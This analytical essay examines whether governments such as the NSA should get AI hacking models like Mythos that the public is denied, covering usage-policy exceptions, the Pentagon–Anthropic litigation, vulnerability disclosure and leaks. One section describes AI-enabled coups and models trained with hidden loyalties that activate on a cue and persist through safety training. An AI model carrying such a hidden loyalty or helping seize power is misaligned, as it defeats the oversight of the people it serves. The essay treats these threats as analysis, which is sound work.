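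It is less clear what follows. If Chinese hackers find a flaw in the software of an American water utility, the utility needs a patch, which an American exploit for a ministry in Beijing won't provide. Offensive work can help indirectly, by revealing an attack in preparation or by making a rival fear retaliation. But the NSA was breaking into foreign networks long before Mythos, so losing one model would hardly end that work.

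The premise also counts against keeping flaws secret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency gains 10 units of benefit by keeping a flaw secret, and that its own country would lose 100 if a rival found and used the same flaw. The benefit outweighs the expected loss only if the chance of a rival doing so is below 10%. The chance may well be that low when few people can find such flaws, but it rises once rivals have a model like Mythos. The more certain officials are that rivals will catch up, the more flaws they should report for repair.

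A second version of the premise is that the state can turn to other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) supports his point, describing how quickly the department was replacing the company. One firm's refusal may therefore change little about what the state can do. But Anthropic refused two uses knowing that others might step in. If it didn't accept "someone else will do it" as a reason to allow mass surveillance, it would have to explain why it accepted the same reason for hacking.

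### Accountability and prevented harm

The third premise is that a state, unlike a criminal, is accountable for what it does. Its courts and legislature could check its conduct, and so could the developer, but the developer can do very little.

In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. These models refuse less often when they handle classified material. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a monitor attached to the models gives each prompt a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic's limits on use are promises in a contract, and it can't read the Pentagon's prompts or change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it.

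Anthropic usually requires ordinary security firms in its vetting programme to let it keep their data and review suspicious requests. A defence agency using Claude Gov gets wider permission and less outside monitoring. Secrecy is a decent reason for less outside monitoring, since no agency could let a private company read its plans, but it leaves all the monitoring to the state's own overseers. Anthropic reportedly has engineers inside the NSA who may see more than the company could from outside, but people who help with an operation are badly placed to police it.

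The premise about preventing harm is the most persuasive of the four. In 2022 the FBI secretly got into the network of Hive, a gang that locked victims' computers and demanded ransoms. The Justice Department said in January 2023 that agents had taken the gang's decryption keys and given them to victims, who avoided about $130 million in ransom demands. When Anthropic first loosened its rules for governments, it gave the example of intelligence warning of a military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it.

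Hive was unusually easy to justify because the targets were criminals in the middle of attacking people, and the FBI gave the keys it took to the victims. Reading a foreign trade ministry's email has neither feature. Cases like Hive justify permitting operations that pass some test, which is narrower than giving an agency general permission. They also don't, on their own, justify favouring states, since a talented vigilante could have stolen the same keys. Most people would still prefer the FBI to do it, because the FBI acts under the law and somebody can punish it for abuses. So the fourth premise depends on the first and the third.

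### From intelligence analysis to offensive operations

Anthropic built an exception for governments into its rules long before Mythos. Its *Usage Policy* forbids ordinary users to look for or exploit flaws in a system without its owner's authorisation, to create malware, and to install tools that intercept communications. But it allows the company to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt these restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal powers, if the contract's restrictions and the safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment".

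The clause openly makes permission depend on who is deploying the model. It isn't limited to the United States or to less capable models, and the company doesn't have to publish the contracts.

Anthropic's exception was narrow when it began in 2024. It let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, such as spotting covert influence campaigns or tracing human traffickers. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation, censorship, weapons design and "malicious cyber operations". The exception covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, the category Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy then used for models that did not need the next level's stronger protections.

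In 2025 Anthropic tightened its rules for the public and reportedly planned to loosen them for the state. It added an explicit ban on compromising computers and networks to its general policy. In October, Axios reported from a single unnamed source that the company planned to let customers such as the Pentagon "deploy and conduct cyber operations, with a human in the loop". The source said these customers had until then used Claude only for work like analysing cyber threats. The plan would also let Claude make recommendations about intelligence, rather than only analyse it.

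By January 2026, the terms that Anthropic's partners accepted for Pentagon work had changed to permit offensive cyber operations, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found. They still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Because the Pentagon oversees the NSA, a contractual basis for the agency's reported offensive work may have existed before anyone used Mythos. It is not publicly known whether those terms cover Mythos, but they make it more likely that the NSA has a separate agreement than that it broke the rule limiting other partners to defensive use.

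Axios's source attributed the expansion to improvements in capability and reliability across the industry. Reliability is a fair reason, because a dependable model is less likely to attack the wrong computer. Greater capability is a reason against the expansion if the worry is what the customer will do with the model. In 2024 Anthropic had treated a model's danger as a reason to deny governments the exception, but two years later, if the reports are right, the NSA was using Anthropic's best hacking model.

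### Laws that leave national security out

Legislators have made similar exceptions, though they exempt state activity from whole sets of duties and not just from a ban on certain uses.

Article 2(3) of the EU's 2024 AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". On paper, the exclusion depends on the system's purpose and not on who deploys it, so a private contractor building a targeting system is outside the Act, while a defence ministry using AI to screen job applicants is inside it. If a company sells a military system for civilian work as well, the Act still applies to the civilian use. The article doesn't specify whose national security counts.

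Article 3 of the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, also from 2024, contains two exemptions. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. A member state also need not apply it to activities that protect national security, on the understanding that the state respects international law, human rights obligations and its own democratic institutions. Each government is the first to judge whether it meets these conditions. An agency that does both military and civilian work, such as the NSA, could argue for whichever exemption suits it.

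California's SB 53, which the governor signed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". A developer therefore doesn't have to plan for lawful NSA operations, but would have to plan for similar operations by French intelligence or California's own police. On a natural reading, the exclusion does not cover the risk that someone steals the model from the NSA, because theft is not a lawful federal activity.

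SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so a spying operation that an NSA officer directs would mostly fall outside the definition even without the exclusion.

| Rule | What it exempts | Which states benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy | Government customers with a tailored contract | Those Anthropic approves |
| EU AI Act | Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes | Not specified |
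| Council of Europe convention | National defence, and security activities on certain conditions | Each member, judging itself first |
| California's SB 53 | Lawful activity of the federal government | The United States only |

All three laws vary the trigger, which is the hardest change to justify. The argument from state authority supports, at most, letting an agency attack certain targets. It doesn't justify excusing anyone from testing the model or guarding its weights.

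Supporters can reply that other law covers the exempted uses, and the preamble to the AI Act does call international law the more suitable framework for lethal force. But lawmakers also had little choice about the exemptions, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and the US Constitution stops California from regulating federal operations. The exemptions are therefore weak evidence that legislators thought state use was safe.

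### All lawful uses

The Pentagon wanted developers to have no say in how it used their models. In autumn 2025, while negotiating to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, it told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in all the department's AI contracts.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), the company said that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans would violate their fundamental rights. Better models could one day remove the first objection, but they would strengthen the second.

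Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed that the Pentagon could use Claude to attack foreign computers, because the existing terms already allowed it. Their public quarrel made Anthropic look like the opponent of unrestricted military AI, which was accurate only for the two points in dispute.

The surveillance exception also depends on whose rights are at stake. If mass surveillance violates fundamental rights, it isn't obvious why only Americans should be protected from it. The best answer is that a government can use surveillance of its own voters to stay in power, while spying on foreigners doesn't threaten its democracy in the same way. In an essay that January, Amodei wrote of "AI abuses within democracies". The argument is sound but incomplete, because it protects democracy in the country that does the spying without protecting the foreigners it spies on.

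On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defence. Congress created the label for suppliers an enemy might use to sabotage military systems, whereas using the Act would have treated Claude as indispensable. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving some up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the label the same day. On March 4, a day after the formal decision, the Pentagon's lead negotiator emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here".

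Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute who had filed a brief for the government, made the government's case most clearly. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argued that a company may decline the government's business, but that it creates "operational uncertainty" when it supplies a vital system and keeps control over lawful military uses. An army can't plan operations around a tool that may refuse an order. This concern has some merit, because training can leave a model refusing some requests whatever the contract permits. But Anthropic can't alter or disable a model the Pentagon already has, so it couldn't have withdrawn the model during an operation.

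### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court in San Francisco ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a chance to respond first. She noted that officials were discussing work on Mythos with Anthropic while calling it a danger to national security, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She also accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

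The appeals court in Washington was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the label during the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial loss to one company against the risk of courts managing how the military gets AI during a war. On September 25 the court upheld the label two to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she didn't think Congress meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

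Lin's ruling on the parallel label remained in effect, so the government had lost under one law and won under the other.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

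The cases concern what happens to a developer that refuses the government certain uses of its model, so neither court had to decide whether a state may use a capability that the public may not. If the September ruling stands, a developer can still set limits on state use, but the government may exclude it for doing so. Anthropic could afford to fight this in court. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts would probably accept "all lawful uses", which would leave the government's own reading of the law as the only limit.

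### A voluntary order and a compulsory directive

While the lawsuits went on, the government also took more control over what everyone else could use. In early June, Trump signed an executive order creating a framework for federal officials to examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary, according to the Associated Press.

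Ten days later, the directive on foreign nationals arrived and led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive was an order under export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic had to obey, though it said the potential security issue officials had raised didn't justify the measure. It restored Mythos to selected organisations only after receiving what *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) described as the government's permission.

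The order made vetting voluntary, but the government could still restrict a model after its release. A developer that skips the month of testing risks a later directive restricting its model, so vetting is less voluntary than it sounds.

The episode also weakens the idea that "the state" is a single deployer with one judgement about safety, so anyone who says the state should decide has to specify which part of it. In the spring, the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a risk while one of its own agencies, the NSA, was using Mythos. In June, parts of the NSA reportedly lost access to Mythos 5 because of White House limits.

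Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations, yet four months later the government was deciding which of Anthropic's private customers could have Mythos. One can defend both positions on the grounds that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But that defence doesn't work for the many states that don't hold elections.

### Which states qualify?

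The hardest problem for this view is that every state can claim the exception. Rival states qualify if statehood is enough, and limiting the exception to trustworthy states requires somebody to judge which states those are.

A rule that let every state use capabilities denied to the public would include North Korea, which the FBI blamed for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025. North Korea's hackers act on their government's orders, presumably legally under North Korean law, and they can point to powerful enemies with better tools. They meet the first two premises about as well as the NSA does. Only accountability and a record of preventing harm could distinguish the NSA from them, and those are reasons to trust some states more than others.

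Where the existing rules call for a judgement, they leave it to Anthropic or to each state itself, and neither is a very good judge. Anthropic earns money from the customers it approves and has no public mandate, so Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" is partly fair. Its home government can also put pressure on it, as happened in February. The American government would be judging its own agencies, and its June directive was based on nationality rather than conduct. An international body would be more neutral, but the states with the strongest cyber forces are unlikely to give it the power to disqualify them.

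One reply accepts the first half of the dilemma and holds that people may have special duties to their own country. An American company can then help the NSA without claiming that the NSA is better than its rivals, much as soldiers on both sides of a war can serve honourably. This view is consistent, and probably close to what many officials believe. But Americans who hold it could no longer object when a Chinese developer arms its own intelligence service, so it can't serve as a common rule for limiting dangerous capabilities. It also fits badly with Anthropic's promise to weigh its models' benefits "to the world".

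Another reply is that imperfect judgement is normal. Governments regularly decide which foreign armies may buy missiles, and the Arms Trade Treaty requires its members to refuse a sale if there is an overriding risk that the buyer will use the weapons for serious violations of humanitarian law. They sometimes judge wrongly, but few people would rather they sold to everyone. Similarly, a developer can confidently refuse to supply a model to North Korea even if it is unsure about supplying one to Turkey.

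This approach works well in easy cases, but it works badly in the most important case here, where Anthropic has to judge a government that can ban its products. An exporter, by contrast, is judging a foreign buyer. A decision in favour of the NSA would be more credible if Anthropic could safely have decided against it.

The most promising reply replaces trust in a country with conditions that outsiders can check. A state might qualify only if a body independent of the agency using the model approves each type of operation, courts can rule against the government, and the agency reports most of the flaws it finds. China's security services would fail the second condition today. Supporters of the NSA should welcome a test that distinguishes it from those services, provided they would accept the result if the NSA failed too.

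The United States would get a mixed result on the courts. A federal judge found that the government had illegally punished an AI company for criticising it, which reflects badly on the government but shows that a judge was willing to rule against it. A month later, however, the appeals court deferred to the government. Both cases were brought by an American company with expensive lawyers and a public grievance. The owner of a hacked server in Shanghai would first have to discover the intrusion, and would then have little hope of a hearing in an American court.

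## The view that states need tighter limits than anyone else

Some people agree that limits should depend on the deployer but think a government should have to meet stricter conditions than a bank before it gets a dangerous model. They argue that a state can do more damage with the same model and is harder to stop.

### More damage and nobody to arrest

A state carried out the costliest cyberattack on record. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that looked like ransomware but destroyed data, and it spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. Hive, the ransomware gang that the FBI infiltrated, had collected a little over $100 million in ransoms. Hive's victims lost more than they paid in ransoms, but NotPetya still did far more damage.

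A model that finds a zero-day supplies one part of an attack, and a large intelligence agency already has most of the rest, including trained operators and passwords from earlier break-ins. So an agency can be a riskier customer than a bank even if it is less likely to misuse the model. As an invented example, suppose the bank has a 1% chance of misusing the model and would then cause 10 units of harm, while the agency has a 0.1% chance and would cause 1,000. The expected harm is 0.1 units from the bank and 1 from the agency. Vetting can lower the chance of misuse, but it doesn't reduce the harm the agency would cause if it did misuse the model.

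Victims of a state also have little recourse. An American citizen living in Maryland sued Ethiopia, alleging that its government had put spyware on his computer and recorded his internet calls. In 2017 the appeals court in Washington dismissed the case. Foreign states are generally immune from such lawsuits unless all of the wrongdoing took place in the United States, and Ethiopia had allegedly planned the spying from abroad.

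For some abilities, this reasoning even supports a threshold that depends on the deployer. Almost any current model can transcribe and summarise a phone call. That is harmless in a dentist's office, but a state that can record every call in the country could use the same ability to watch everybody at once. A threshold based only on what the model can do would either miss that danger or restrict the dentist too. Finding zero-days, however, is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, so for Mythos the argument supports the same threshold for everyone, with stricter safeguards and narrower permission for states.

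### Seizing power without soldiers

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most detailed version of this worry, which is about what a government might do at home. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields that matter for seizing power. A coup using such AI could happen even in an established democracy. According to a summary of the same title by Forethought, the research group that published the work, the people most likely to stage one are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

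The longer summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out that today even dictators rely on other people. They need soldiers to fire and civil servants to carry out orders, and both can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners planned to storm the Russian parliament, but officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused, and the coup collapsed within days.

A leader who replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems could have those systems trained to obey only the leader, which would leave nobody to refuse orders. An elected president could do this openly and present it as modernisation.

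Someone could also hide a loyalty in a system that appears to serve everyone. An executive might have a model trained to behave normally until a certain moment and then help one person take over. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and every army that bought them would be using models with the same hidden loyalty. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a model trained to misbehave on a particular cue can keep doing so after ordinary safety training. Making a loyalty survive several generations of models would be much harder.

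Exclusive access is the mechanism closest to the NSA's case. A few senior people in a company or government could be the only ones with superhuman systems for developing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and could use them to build up power until a coup was possible. With the hacking system alone, they could read their opponents' messages, learn which officers were likely to resist and cut off communications on the day of the coup. Opponents without a comparable system would struggle to find and fix the flaws it exploited in time. Davidson and colleagues describe two ways access could become this narrow. One AI project may get far ahead of the others, or a few people may control the leading project.

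Mythos doesn't give anyone this kind of power. An agency that uses it still needs a large human staff, some of whom would probably refuse to spy on the president's opponents or would tell a journalist. We also have no track record for estimating how likely an AI-enabled coup is, and ordinary coups in rich, long-established democracies have been very rare. For now, the argument supports writing rules early more than it supports taking Mythos away from the NSA.

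Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several stakeholders. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

The advice to share is hard to reconcile with the decision to withhold Mythos. The reasoning behind that advice implies that giving a model only to the NSA would be the worst arrangement. In April dozens of companies also had Mythos, which reduced the danger of exclusive access, but the civilian cyber defence agency CISA did not have it. Developers could reduce that danger without a public release by also giving the model to the bodies that are supposed to oversee an agency, such as the technical staff of a congressional committee.

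The advice about suppliers fits recent events better, since the Pentagon made agreements with eight companies in May. If one supplier's model had a hidden loyalty, the others might not share it. But Hegseth wanted the same "any lawful use" term in all the department's AI contracts, which makes the eight suppliers a weaker check because they have all promised not to object.

Anthropic's policy contains a precedent for setting the tightest limits on the most powerful people. Once a model can automate research, Anthropic recommends that developers restrict their staff's ability to get around the internal rules on its use, "up to and including the company's CEO". This is a recommendation to the industry, not a promise. But if a chief executive shouldn't be able to use such a model unchecked, it is hard to see why the head of an intelligence agency should.

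### If governments go without

Withholding a model from an accountable government could shift power towards less accountable people, because the developer still has the model and rival states eventually will too. Nobody elected the developer's executives, who are themselves on the list of likely coup leaders, and a government can't supervise companies well if it knows less about hacking than they do. The rival states may have no independent courts.

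This reply works against a ban on state use, but less well against conditions on that use. An agency can have a model and still need a second body's approval to use it, just as police have guns but need a warrant to search a house. Approval takes time, though, and an operation against a ransomware gang may not be able to wait a week.

The record of American surveillance suggests that accountable governments need such conditions and that the conditions can work. Under a law called Section 702, the government collects foreigners' messages from American companies, and the FBI may search the collection for information about Americans. A surveillance court's opinion, made public in 2023, described more than 278,000 improper searches. In one case, the FBI searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate.

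The abuse came to light because each search left a record and Justice Department lawyers audited those records. The FBI then changed its rules, and its searches for Americans fell by about 96% in the following year, though a single huge batch in 2021 inflates that figure. Tighter limits on AI hacking could work as well only if someone outside the agency can see what the agency does.

### How American agencies decide to keep a flaw

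The United States already has a procedure for one part of the problem. Through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), the government decides whether to tell a software maker about a zero-day or keep it for its own use. The White House published the VEP charter in November 2017.

An agency that finds a new flaw that isn't publicly known submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. Other agencies have five working days to say whether they have a stake and whether they agree. If they disagree, their experts try to resolve it before it goes to a review board, which normally meets once a month. The board votes if it can't reach consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the maker should hear within about a week. The board reconsiders any decision to keep a flaw secret every year.

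Ten bodies sit on the board: the departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, the CIA, the White House budget office, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the spy agencies. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department and also runs the secretariat. Some members, such as Commerce, have good reasons to want flaws fixed. But all ten answer to the president, so the process offers little protection if the president cares too much about spying, though it can correct an agency that does.

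Under the charter, the board considers how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether the maker could fix it and users would install the fix. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence, police work or military operations, taking into account whether the agency could get the same result another way. The board also considers relations with industry and other countries. It can choose a middle course, such as telling users how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

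The exceptions are harder to assess because the details are in a classified annex. Agreements with partners and "sensitive operations" can keep a flaw out of the normal review. The agency has to report such flaws to the head of the board, and the other members learn how many there are. In 2016, before the charter, the FBI paid a contractor to get into a dead attacker's iPhone and then said it couldn't submit the method for review because it hadn't bought the technical details. The terms on which the NSA uses Mythos aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether an exception covers flaws the model finds.

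According to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the agencies disclosed 39 flaws in the fiscal year ending in September 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten came from earlier years. The ten are mildly reassuring because they show that the board sometimes changes its mind.

The count doesn't show how many flaws the agencies kept. Thirty-nine disclosures would be nearly all the flaws if the agencies reviewed 40, but less than 10% if they reviewed 400. In 2015 the NSA said it had released more than 91% of the flaws that went through its own review, but the ones it kept could still have been the most dangerous. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, ODNI must send Congress's intelligence committees a fuller, classified report each year with the numbers of flaws submitted, disclosed and excluded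 from review.

ODNI is also supposed to publish how many of the disclosed flaws were later fixed. For 2023, it reported that number as unknown. The duty to publish dates from 2018, but Zero Day noted that ODNI had released a count only for 2023.

### Flaws found at machine speed

The review board would need to work very differently if agencies started finding flaws as fast as Anthropic's partners do. Project Glasswing verified at least 129,000 flaws in about six months. If American agencies found one hundredth as many in the same time, they would have about 215 a month. A board that met for one eight-hour day each month would have just over two minutes to discuss each one. If the agencies settled nine out of ten beforehand, the board would have about 22 minutes for each of the rest, which is tight but possible.

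Yearly reconsideration is the weaker point. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile of zero-days within a year. At that rate, waiting a year between reviews is fairly safe. If AI made rediscovery ten times as fast, the chance that outsiders would find a given flaw within a year would rise to about 44%. To keep the chance of rediscovery between reviews at 5.7%, the board would have to reconsider every flaw it kept about every five weeks. If it also had ten times as many flaws to review, it would have a hundred times as much work.

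The simplest remedy is to disclose by default. An agency could report every flaw its model found unless it named a specific operation that needed the flaw, and permission to keep the flaw secret could expire after a few weeks. The agency would lose less under this rule than it would have in 2017, because it can use the model to find another flaw after disclosing one. The exceptions would need to be narrow, or the rule would not cover the flaws that matter most.

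Given how few of Glasswing's findings VulnCheck could confirm as fixed, the government would have to help write the patches too.

Even a much faster VEP would check only part of what an agency does with a model. Its board decides what happens to a flaw but not whose network the agency may enter, and it never reviews an attack that relies on a stolen password or a badly configured server.

### What developers and evaluators can see

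The developer usually can't watch the rest, though it is the obvious candidate to do so. A federal court found that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov. In February, Anthropic said that its two exceptions, for surveillance and autonomous weapons, had not affected any government mission "to the best of our knowledge". Without seeing the prompts, Anthropic can't know much more about this than what officials told it.

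Outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports would not see classified information. For an external review under its policy, Anthropic removes only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. This allows broad access to trade secrets, but the law forbids sharing classified information. The reviewers must also keep national security matters confidential, though they may comment on whether a redaction was justified.

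The reviewers do sometimes challenge a company's conclusions on other subjects. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had read a private version of Anthropic's report.

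METR now has staff inside Anthropic, with access that Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as "employee-like". Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, including customer data. An intelligence agency is a customer, so that category could cover much of what METR might learn about the NSA.

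Redactions have limited what METR can show even when no secret agency is involved. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions, so readers know that they have to take more on trust.

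OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The first assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use", according to the company, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine their developers' control. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. None of these assessments covers what a government customer does with a finished model.

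Critics also think the assessors see too little inside OpenAI. In September, Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised them employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee not on an approved list, and that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined.

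More access would fix those complaints, but it wouldn't reveal classified use, because even evaluators who see everything an employee sees can't read prompts that never reach the company. If the reports about Anthropic's engineers at the NSA are right, those engineers may know more, but secrecy laws would stop them from telling METR or even a colleague without clearance.

An evaluator could still report useful facts without revealing a target, such as whether the developer supplies any agency with a model that has weaker safeguards, what the contract forbids, and whether the developer has any way to detect a breach. The companies have room to add such reporting because, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

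### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) gives an estimate of 120 children killed. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* put the total at 150 or more soon after the strike and noted that the UN had not confirmed a number.

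The explanation for the strike has not been established. Channel 4 News relayed a New York Times story in which officials described preliminary findings that outdated targeting data may have led American forces to hit the school by mistake.

Claude's role is even less certain. According to The Next Web, Claude was part of the AI system behind the Pentagon's strikes on 1,000 targets during the war's first day. That doesn't show that Claude helped select the school, or that anyone used it for that strike. Amodei told Bloomberg in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played.

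Amodei also said the use hadn't violated Anthropic's policies, because "a human made that final call, not Claude", as quoted by Amnesty International USA. He could consistently say this without knowing Claude's role, since the rule concerns who decides, not what the decision is based on. But he didn't have access to the prompts, so he was presumably relying on the military's account of the process.

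A human decision may also be a weak safeguard at this speed. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many officers work at once, and planners had probably prepared much of the list before the war, so each target surely got more time than that. Only the Pentagon can say how much more, and whether anyone checked if the building was still in military use.

In June President Trump said that the incident was still under investigation and that nobody had done it "on purpose". The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make Hegseth release the findings with a bill that would limit his travel funds until he did, according to Amnesty International USA. Newsweek reported in late November that the Pentagon still hadn't released them.

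Congress at least knew what to ask for, because a missile leaves a ruined building and graves that satellites can photograph. If an agency used Mythos to break into the wrong hospital's network, the hospital might never learn who was responsible, or even that a break-in had happened.

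## Does a restricted capability stay with those it was given to?

Every rule that gives trusted users more access than others relies on the capability staying with those users. The capability can spread even if all of them behave well. Somebody may steal the model or use it without permission. The model's outputs, especially working exploits, may leak even if the model itself does not. Another developer may also build an equally capable model, which would make theft unnecessary.

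In its April plan, OpenAI listed distillation, leaks and theft among the dangers it guards against. Distillation means training a new model on a stronger model's answers, so anyone who collects enough of them can build a rival. OpenAI expected that advanced hacking ability would "almost certainly" spread around the world, whatever any one company did.

### A flaw the NSA kept

The best-known leak of a restricted hacking tool, EternalBlue, happened long before Mythos. EternalBlue exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files. An attacker could use it to run code on another machine without the user clicking on anything, so a program carrying it could spread by itself. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue to gather intelligence for more than five years. The agency didn't tell Microsoft about the flaw during that time.

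In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the NSA. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got the tools. The agency eventually warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited. Microsoft released a fix on March 14, 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on April 14.

The WannaCry ransomware, which used the NSA's leaked EternalBlue exploit, began spreading on May 12, 2017. Within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and it might have spread much further if a British researcher hadn't found a way to stop it. Hospitals in England cancelled about 19,000 appointments, and the British government put the cost to the health service at £92 million. One widely quoted estimate of the worldwide damage was $4 billion. The United States blamed North Korea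 for the attack.

The Russian attack NotPetya followed on June 27 and cost more than $10 billion by the White House's estimate. It also used EternalBlue, but it spread with stolen passwords as well, so some of that damage would have happened without the NSA's exploit.

The NSA attacked none of these victims. The danger came from what the agency was storing, so a developer or court that examined its conduct and found no fault would still have missed the danger.

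In the NSA's defence, Microsoft released a fix 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya, and many victims hadn't installed it. But if the agency had reported the flaw five years earlier, far fewer machines would still have been exposed.

The CIA also lost its hacking tools. WikiLeaks began publishing them in March 2017, and a court later convicted a former CIA programmer of leaking them. The CIA admitted in its own review that it might never have noticed the loss if the thief had quietly given the material to a foreign state.

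Using an exploit can also expose it to others. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them after observing an NSA attack. Vetting an agency's staff and securing its servers doesn't prevent this, because the agency has to send the exploit to the target to use it.

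### Bigger stocks and faster repairs

A model like Mythos could give an agency many more exploits to lose. Mythos produced 181 Firefox exploits, but that count overstates the stock because two fixes would have disabled most of them. The number of flaws is a better measure, and Project Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 by October.

As an invented example, suppose an agency keeps 20 software flaws secret, has a 2% chance each year of losing them all, and each lost flaw would cause 5 units of damage. The expected damage is 2 units a year. With 200 flaws, the expected damage is 20 units a year if nothing else changes. The damage per flaw might fall, since criminals can only use so many at once. It might also rise, because software makers would have to fix 200 flaws in a hurry while attackers were already using them.

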